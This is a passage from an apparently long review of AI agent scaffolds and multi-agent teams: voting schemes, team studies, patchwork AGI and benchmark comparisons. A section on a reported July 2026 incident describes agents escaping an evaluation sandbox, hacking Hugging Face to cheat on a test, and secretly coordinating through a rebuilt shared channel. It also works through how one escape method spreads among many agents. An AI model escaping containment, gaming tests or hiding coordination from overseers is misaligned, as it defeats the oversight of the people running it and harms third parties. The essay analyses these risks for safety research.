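Voting works best when a task consists of small steps with definite answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a voting system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone succeed reliably only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

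MAKER gives each move to a fresh call to the model. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and then goes on to the next move. If each vote is correct with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

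(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that errs on one step in ten needs a lead of eight votes, which takes about ten votes per step, while one that errs on one step in a thousand needs a lead of three, which takes about three. So a model with a hundred times the error rate can do the same job with about three times as many calls. This is the strongest case for building a reliable system out of unreliable parts, but it depends on the errors being independent. If the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one at even one of the million steps, voting will probably confirm the mistake.

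Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, and a required lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly. They had first tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, shared errors were more common than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of faulty reasoning, so the scaffold discarded them instead of trying to repair them. The main benefit was that several votes were wrong together at fewer steps.

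The researchers decided what counted as a step and supplied the strategy, although models often suggest the same strategy when asked. They did this to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could think of one. A short conventional program also solves the puzzle. MAKER therefore shows that a scaffold can supply persistence and error correction over a very large number of steps, but the planning that Ruthenis's argument concerns was done before the run began.

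The small steps were essential. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with a 1% chance of error per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and matching answers would take a very long time to appear. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents vote on how to divide up a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Plans for open-ended work will be harder to vote on because two good plans are rarely identical.

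### Teams on more ordinary tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested teams of agents on tasks that are not divided into steps in advance. (This Kim is not the one behind *Elicitation or Expansion?*.) They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. Some teams had a coordinating agent that assigned the work and checked the results. In others, the agents debated as equals, or worked under a coordinator but had some direct discussion with each other. In the simplest teams, the agents did not communicate, and a program joined their outputs together without a vote.

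The table shows average success rates for three of these arrangements.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

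Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on the web and office tasks. Across all teams and tasks, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%.

The execution records suggest that the results vary so much because some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. But crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three actions in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

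Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than its precision suggests. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and the effect that represents the threshold is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for this. Debate helped a little on the office tasks, even though a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, and a coordinator did harm on the command-line tasks, even though a single agent succeeded less often than that. How well a task divides into parts seems at least as important as how hard it is. The software and command-line figures are also rough, since each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

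The fixed budget fairly separates the effect of organisation from that of greater token use, but it limits what the study can show about danger. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens on average, which is very little for long work, and a team had to share them. Someone determined to cause harm could give every agent a full budget. Total token use would still rise quickly, because the total number of turns in the study grew faster than the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar for teams building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and both per-agent and total use increased beyond that.

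The closest test of whether a strong coordinator can make up for weak workers is Kim and colleagues' experiments on the web task, which combined strong and weak models in the same team. Strong workers with a weak coordinator did better than weak workers with a strong one. For Anthropic's models, strong workers with a weak coordinator also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. But on average, mixed teams with a coordinator had a success rate 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model.

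### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at the failures themselves. They examined seven popular systems on over 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators, and produced a classification called MAST. The published version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* adds a collection of more than 1,600 records of agents at work. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

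- System design, such as an agent that disobeys its instructions, repeats steps or does not know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents, such as one that ignores another's message or withholds information it needs. ("Misalignment" here means poor coordination.)
- Verification, where the system checks its result badly or not at all.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an early version attributed 42% of failures to the first group, 37% to the second and 21% to the third. These shares are only a rough guide, because *Maat* (2026) reports that the percentages changed in later revisions.

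A single agent can also disobey instructions or check its work badly, so only the middle group is specific to teams. MAST classifies failures but does not compare each team with a single agent on the same task, so it cannot show how many failures the team caused. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison with human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. The comparison is reasonable, but a more capable model should at least be better at following instructions and asking for missing information.

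People have usually done the organising in the successful cases. For OpenAI's million-line product, Ryan Lopopolo's team had to supply the tools and structure that the agents lacked. OpenAI uses the product internally and has let outsiders test it. Gertler and colleagues connect the project with what they call enveloping, which means reshaping an environment until limited intelligence is enough to work in it. Factories do this when they arrange a production line around simple robots. Even a small program can be expensive to produce. Anthropic's video game program cost $200, and a person had also designed the team's roles.

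### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence could first appear in a network of agents that nobody designed as a team, even if no individual agent has it. They call such a network a patchwork AGI.

They begin with the unevenness of current models, which can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Scaffolds add to this by making an agent better at one kind of work and sometimes worse at others. Businesses also have a reason to buy a cheap specialist when a leading model would cost more than the task is worth. This produces a large population of agents with different skills, and shared communication standards increasingly let them find one another and pass on work. In their example, one agent collects company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinator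 writes the report. With enough skills available, the network might be able to do nearly everything a person can.

The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents. A sudden change of this kind would be a clear example of a scaffold taking a system across the threshold without a new model. Tomašev and colleagues think people might not notice immediately, because no company would have a single system to test. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, over a wide range of subjects, and for clusters of agents that stay in close contact.

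The financial report is a favourable example for the hypothesis. Each agent has a tool that the others lack, and a single agent with all the tools might be able to write the report alone. Kim and colleagues also found the largest gains from teamwork in financial analysis, while teams did much worse than single agents at crafting in Minecraft. A network could send sequential tasks like crafting to one agent, but it would then be no better at them than its best member. This is a problem for the hypothesis because general intelligence has to include the ability to carry out long chains of dependent steps.

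Two of the advantages that Tomašev and colleagues describe are also in some tension. Copies of one model may cooperate more easily, but they have the same gaps and make the same mistakes. Agents with different models and owners can fill each other's gaps, but they find it harder to work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise when agents act for different people and keep private information. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the skill it needs, or it may delegate work and then not use the result.

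People might also fill the gaps, which makes the hypothesis harder to assess. Almost any set of agents could count as generally intelligent if it could hire a human expert for whatever it could not do. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this arguably trivialises the idea, but reply that a network would still qualify in a weaker sense if it set the goals and coordinated the work itself, and used people only for narrow or physical tasks. This seems a sensible distinction, but very little of the evidence on teams concerns agents that set their own goals.

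The largest teams in the experiments by Kim and colleagues had nine agents, so the results provide little evidence about networks of thousands. Agents in such networks might specialise in useful ways or spend most of their effort on messaging each other. Goemans and colleagues make the more cautious point that widespread use of AI could produce a collective capability that nobody can predict by testing a single model.

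Meyerson and colleagues, by contrast, think that dividing work into tiny steps would make AI safer, because each agent sees only a small part of the task and has little opportunity to conspire with others. Both views can be right, because MAKER's designers controlled exactly what each agent saw and where its answer went, whereas nobody would have that control in a patchwork AGI.

### The Hugging Face incident

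In July 2026, a group of agents coordinated without anyone having planned it while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what it believed was an isolated environment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises OpenAI's preliminary account. The models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

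According to a timeline that CSIS cites, the coordination began weeks before the attack, when models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI discovered the coordination after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated the channel, which they later used during the attack.

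Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 63%. If the agents are isolated, probably no more than one or two will escape, but if a successful agent can post its method to a shared channel, all the others can follow. The agents can also reliably check a method by trying it, since it either works or fails.

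The incident supports the claim by Tomašev and colleagues that agents can combine their efforts without a central coordinator. It does not show that many weak models make a strong system, because these agents ran on frontier models that could already carry out much of a cyberattack. To measure how much the number of agents contributed, researchers would have to compare such a group with one agent given the same total computing time, and repeat the comparison with weaker models.

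## How much a scaffold adds to a fixed model

Researchers comparing scaffolds in 2023 had no common unit for gains measured on different tests, such as programming and question answering. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed converting each gain into the amount of extra training that would produce it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

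Let C be the computation that went into training a model. Measure the model's score with some improvement, such as a new scaffold. Then estimate C′, the training computation that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much on that test as training with five times the computation would have.

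Their clearest example for scaffolds is LATS, in which a model explores a tree of possible solutions, runs its code and reflects on what went wrong. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Common estimates put the training computation at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the scaffold improved performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation would have. But LATS tries five options at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each option, so it can make 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls where an ordinary prompt makes one. The scaffold therefore replaced computation during training with computation during use. This is worthwhile for someone who needs only a few answers, because even 80 calls use very little computation compared with training a model.

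Epoch AI's summary of the study gives the main result as gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation for less than 1% of the training cost. That figure covers only the one-time cost of any further training. Some methods also made each answer up to about 100 times more expensive.

The survey's headline covers further training on better data as well as scaffolds, and several of the survey's tool-using systems needed changes to their weights. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its developers trained to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation, but this produced a different model rather than the same model in a new scaffold.

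Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds because a bare model could not do the task. One of their examples is an agent that runs chemical experiments with laboratory equipment. No amount of extra training would let a model do this without a connection to the equipment, so C′ does not exist. The measure therefore cannot be applied where the scaffold contributes most.

The conversion from score gains to training computation can also be sensitive to small changes in the inputs. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training computation. If every tenfold increase adds 15 points, the 39-point gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the difference between the models had been 20 points, the factor would be about 90. Davidson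 and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, call this estimate very uncertain and warn that a high figure may mean only that extra training does little to improve scores on that test.

### Training against scaffold design

In 2024, METR ran its own comparison to see how much safety margin a test should leave for improvements people make later. The 195 tasks were moderately easy, such as fixing a server fault or building a small web service, and METR had not used any of them to develop its agents.

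METR's simplest scaffold was a loop with a command line and Python. With it, the original GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The version released in June 2023, after this further training, completed 30%. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold by adding tools for editing files and browsing the web and adjusting the prompts. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

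OpenAI's training therefore made about three times as much difference as METR's scaffold design. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold helped about as much as the training did. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. This is modest evidence against Christiano's "dry tinder" idea, that existing models have a lot of unused ability which better scaffolds could quickly bring out.

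However, even METR's simplest scaffold was a working agent, so the 8 points measure what further design added to it, not what a scaffold adds to a bare model. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4 and expected substantial room for improvement, which probably makes the effect of training look too large. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did noticeably worse than the simplest scaffold with the same model, so a scaffold can easily make an agent worse. METR could not use methods like LATS, which rely on feedback on several submissions, because its tasks allowed only one. A scaffold that gives a tenfold gain on HumanEval may therefore not help on such tasks.

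### A 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3

The largest well-known recent effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Agents score higher if they finish levels in fewer actions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold.

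The two scaffolds differ in what the model keeps between calls. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse its earlier work.

Astra's higher-scoring run, which used the Provider Adapter, cost $19,000, while the Standard run cost $26,000. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the Standard run used the maximum reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter run used a lower setting, "high". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. Presumably it spent less effort reworking what it had already understood.

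An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same weakness. It scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own scaffold, which kept the reasoning and summarised old context. The two scores come from different sets of games, so comparing them exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain.

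The model still mattered more than the scaffold. In the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol, and switching to the Provider Adapter added another 37.2 points to Astra's score. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so credited the model with both gains. Sol, the older model, scored lower with its reasoning preserved than Astra did without preserved reasoning. This is a rough version of the test needed to assess the threshold argument, which compares an older model in a good scaffold with a newer one in a simpler scaffold.

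François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if developers report them and their cost. By those criteria, the Provider Adapter is a fair way to run Astra. The Standard scaffold may have limited Astra's performance, rather than the Provider Adapter giving it a new ability.

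### Large spreads on coding tests

The largest difference on a coding test comes from *Pairing Matters* (2026), which evaluates 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The choice of scaffold changed one model's success rate by up to 44 points, and no scaffold was best for every model. The study compares the number of model calls only among the "iterative configurations", so apparently at least one scaffold did not work in a loop. The 44-point gap may therefore come partly from having a loop, which SWE-agent had already shown to make a large difference.

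Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that two other studies found spreads of more than 20 points. In *Harness-bench* (2026), average scores across six scaffolds differed by up to 23.8 points. In *Claw-SWE-bench* (2026), scores for five scaffolds with the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. One of those five scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one and the same model. This difference of 54.3 points is about twice the spread between the five scaffolds. A scaffold can therefore score poorly because its adapter is inadequate.

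*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a large effect with a clearer cause. Lewis limited the context window to 20,480 tokens and gave the agent eight minutes for each of 169 software repairs. The agent completed 43 repairs when it kept its whole conversation in order. It completed 72 when the scaffold shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or got stuck. The same scaffold also helped three other models without adjustment. Most current models have much larger windows, so this result mainly shows how much context management matters when space is short.

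### Small differences between working scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, which their developers optimised for their own models, give longer time horizons than METR's general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

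A result near 50% shows that the data favour neither scaffold, but it does not prove that the two are equally good. METR still doubts that they differ much. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. Earlier tests with other models had not found major improvements either. But METR's automatic tasks may miss some of what Claude Code and Codex do well for interactive users.

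Results on command-line tasks are similar. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open scaffolds, with nearly the same instructions and 15 minutes for each of 50 tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded on 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold changed the success rate by 4 to 10 points, so on this evidence neither change clearly matters more.

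Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used private tasks to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. On average, Opus therefore scored 1.25 points lower in its company's scaffold than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. The study is too small to establish that the scaffolds are equal, since the 95% interval for Opus runs from 10.0 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold to 7.5 points higher.

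Liu and Han of Shandong University provide the most careful comparison. They tested seven models with three scaffolds on tasks from a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. Mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, has only a command line, and does not manage its context. OpenCode falls between the two. The table shows the success rates of the four models they tested on the larger task set, with both results where they repeated a run.

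| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |

Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by only 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes mini-SWE-agent as about 100 lines of Python. It also reports that HarnessTax, a Berkeley study, ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal scaffold with four tools, and also found differences of only a few points.

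The exceptions depend on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds. It did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. 34 of its attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code reached its limit even more often but prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

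Further work on a scaffold does not necessarily improve results. Liu and Han cite a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model. It found no significant improvement, although token use nearly doubled. They also cite *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), in which scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. Part of that contrast arises because it compared more models than scaffolds, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number compared. After adjusting for this, scores still vary about 2.4 times as much across models as across scaffolds, assuming both sets follow a bell curve.

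### How much of a difference is chance

An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even when nothing has changed. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same model and scaffold differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which model and scaffold were used. They therefore compared each change of scaffold with a repeat of the same run.

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in one scaffold and q in another. Two runs in the first scaffold have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs in the second with probability 2q(1 − q). A run in each has different outcomes with probability p + q − 2pq, which exceeds the average of the other two figures by exactly

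(p − q)².

The extra disagreement after a change of scaffold therefore measures how far the scaffold alters the model's chances on individual tasks.

On the 45 hardest tasks, the median disagreement was 13% when Liu and Han repeated a run, 13% when they changed the scaffold, and 26% when they changed the model. The extra 13 points from changing the model correspond to a typical difference of about 36 points in the chance of solving a task (√0.13 ≈ 0.36). The extra disagreement from changing the scaffold was about zero, but with so few tasks, an excess of 1 or 2 points could go unnoticed. That would correspond to typical differences of 10 to 14 points on individual tasks.

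Chance also limits what small studies can find. If two scaffolds have different outcomes on a share f of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is roughly √(f/n). At f = 13%, it is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. A real difference needs to be nearly three times the standard error for a study to be likely to detect it, so 445 tasks are usually enough to detect a difference of about 5 points, but a study with 45 can easily miss one of 12 points. The 8-point gap that Vats and Golev found with 50 tasks could be due to chance.

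### Why some effects are large and others small

How much a scaffold adds depends heavily on what the scaffold it is compared with lacks. SWE-agent's ninefold gain was over a single call with no tools. Astra's gain came from keeping reasoning that the other scaffold discarded, and Lewis's came at least partly from freeing space in a very small context window. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent both let a model read files, edit them, run commands and see the results, and Claude Code's extra engineering adds little to the success rate on these tasks.

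This pattern helps explain how people can believe both that scaffolds are essential and that they hardly matter. The small effects are good evidence that a tester using a competent coding scaffold will seldom miss a large amount of ability that another existing scaffold would have shown. They are weaker evidence about the best scaffold anyone could build, because studies can test only existing scaffolds.

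The gain from a scaffold also depends on the type of task. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in an agent based on Codex, encouraging it to stop and report when it had difficulties. A small program then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, but results on command-line tasks barely changed. Rodionov also had the program restart lost games automatically, which closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap with an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3. The agent had already read the rule about restarting but evidently did not use it reliably.

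One plausible explanation is that the files in a software project record much of the agent's work. A coding agent that forgets what it has done can read the files and rerun the tests, whereas an agent that forgets the rules of an unfamiliar game has to rediscover them. If so, memory should matter more in long negotiations or deceptions than in software repair, and tests of coding agents may underestimate how much scaffolds add to negotiation and deception. Nobody has tested this directly yet.

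An average can also hide opposite effects. Within Arjmandi's near-zero result for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points ahead on 19 problems from programming contests. These differences nearly cancel out when weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. It did not appear with GPT-5.5.

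The number of tokens explains some gains but not others. LATS used about 80 times as much computation as a single answer, and Rodionov's changes made the agent more expensive, so neither result separates the effect of better organisation from the effect of more work. But Astra did better with fewer tokens. Vats and Golev report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one scaffold with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million. Liu and Han found that each task GLM-5.3-Flash solved cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in success. Extra tokens help only if the scaffold uses them for something useful, such as another attempt that it can check.

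### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

A comparison should use the same model version and reasoning setting. The two Astra scores do not fully meet this condition, although the difference in settings probably put the higher-scoring run at a disadvantage. The agents also need the same access to information. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the human programmer's repair from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents' web access.

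Scaffold comparisons should also use the same time and token limits and the same rule for scoring unfinished work. Arjmandi stopped each agent after 20 minutes and tested whatever repair it had produced. With Claude Opus 4.8 in deepagents, 32 of 160 runs reached the limit, and 11 of those had already produced a working repair. If Arjmandi had counted all 32 as failures, deepagents would have fallen from 50% to about 43%, and Anthropic's scaffold would have appeared almost 6 points ahead.

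Token counts are hard to compare because companies report them differently. Some include text stored from an earlier call in the input total, and others list it separately. Arjmandi's software at first counted the stored text twice for deepagents, turning 1,000 tokens in one example into 1,950, and he later withdrew the cost figures based on it. The 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task that Vats and Golev found between OpenCode and Goose may also be unreliable. For Qwen, Goose's count works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a scaffold that resends its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause.

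Researchers should also repeat runs with the same setup and use enough tasks to detect a difference of the expected size. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Someone who had made only the second run would have reported that the scaffold had a real effect.

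It is harder to equalise the effort that goes into each scaffold. A developer who spends months adjusting one scaffold and an afternoon connecting another is partly measuring that difference in effort, as the two adapters in *Claw-SWE-bench* show. Adjusting both equally, and only on tasks outside the final test, would help. But equal treatment can also remove the features under study. OpenCode had no setting to limit its turns in Vats and Golev's experiment, so they left it without one and treated such controls as part of the scaffold. This is reasonable if the aim is to choose a product. To find out why one scaffold works better, researchers have to change one part at a time, as Rodionov did with a single instruction. (Later sections ask whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds and whether the gains extend to harder tasks.)

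## Greater reliability or greater reach

Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's success rate on 100 tasks from 20% to 40%. The model may have been solving 40 tasks half the time, and now solves the same 40 every time. Or it may have been solving 20 tasks every time, and now also solves 20 others that it had always failed. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second would show that the scaffold lets the model do something it could not do before. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from an average score whether a scaffold has taken a model across a threshold.

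In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, discussed earlier for its scaffold search, Kim and colleagues use "elicitation" to mean succeeding more often on tasks that were already solvable, and "expansion" to mean solving a wider range of tasks. The usual sense of "elicitation" is broader and covers any ability a model already has, including one it could not use with its old scaffold.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

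Pass@1 is the average success rate in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by running each task n times, where n is at least k, and counting the successes, c. For one task, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, and it is zero when there are fewer than k failures to choose from. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

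The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives too low a result on average when p is the measured success rate. With one success in ten attempts, it puts pass@5 at 41%. The estimate should be 50%, because half of all possible groups of five attempts contain the success.

Two invented agents show how a ranking can change. Both attempt each of four tasks ten times. Agent A succeeds 9, 9, 0 and 0 times, and agent B succeeds 3, 3, 3 and 1 times.

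| Attempts allowed (k) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 50% | 81% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |

A is more reliable and B has greater reach. Which is more dangerous depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Someone guessing the password to a stolen file can keep trying when B fails, but an agent trying to deceive its overseers might be caught the first time it fails.

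A scaffold that only makes each step more reliable can also extend a model's reach on long tasks. In the earlier calculation, a model that got 90% of steps right completed a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. A good check with one retry at each step raised the success rate to 15%, which brought the task within practical reach.

Whether a task is within an agent's reach also depends on the number of attempts. An agent that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right answer.

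Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had mainly made the models produce their existing solutions more often.

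Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found the opposite on questions that require two linked searches. Their trained agent was slightly behind with one attempt per question and ahead by 81% to 77% with 64 attempts. But it gained only five questions out of 100 and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How Kim and colleagues tested scaffolds

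Kim and colleagues used the same method to compare scaffolds, keeping the weights fixed. In their Meta-Harness searches, Claude Opus 5 rewrote the scaffold over 20 rounds, producing up to two new versions in each. The final test used tasks that were not used in the search or selection. Opus 5 is far more capable than the models that used the scaffolds, so the scaffold code may contain some of Opus 5's planning.

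| Tasks | Model | Starting scaffold | Stronger system for comparison | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses, criminal charges and chemical ingredients | GPT-OSS-20B | A prompt with labelled examples | GPT-OSS-120B | 64 |
| 300 HotpotQA questions | Qwen3-8B | Two searches, then an answer | Qwen3-32B | 128 |
| 168 AppWorld tasks | GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort | A ReAct loop | The same model, high reasoning effort | 128 |

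The numbers in the models' names are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. The stronger systems all used the starting scaffold. Comparing the optimised and starting scaffolds on the same model tests whether the model's reach has grown. Comparing the model in its optimised scaffold with a stronger system tests whether a scaffold can substitute for a larger model or for more reasoning.

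Kim and colleagues also had to change the scoring. HotpotQA usually requires an exact match, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" was marked wrong when the reference answer was "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, the 32B model scored lower than the 8B model in single attempts. The researchers instead accepted correct answers inside longer sentences, because otherwise a scaffold could raise the score just by making the model's answers shorter.

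### One attempt and sixty-four

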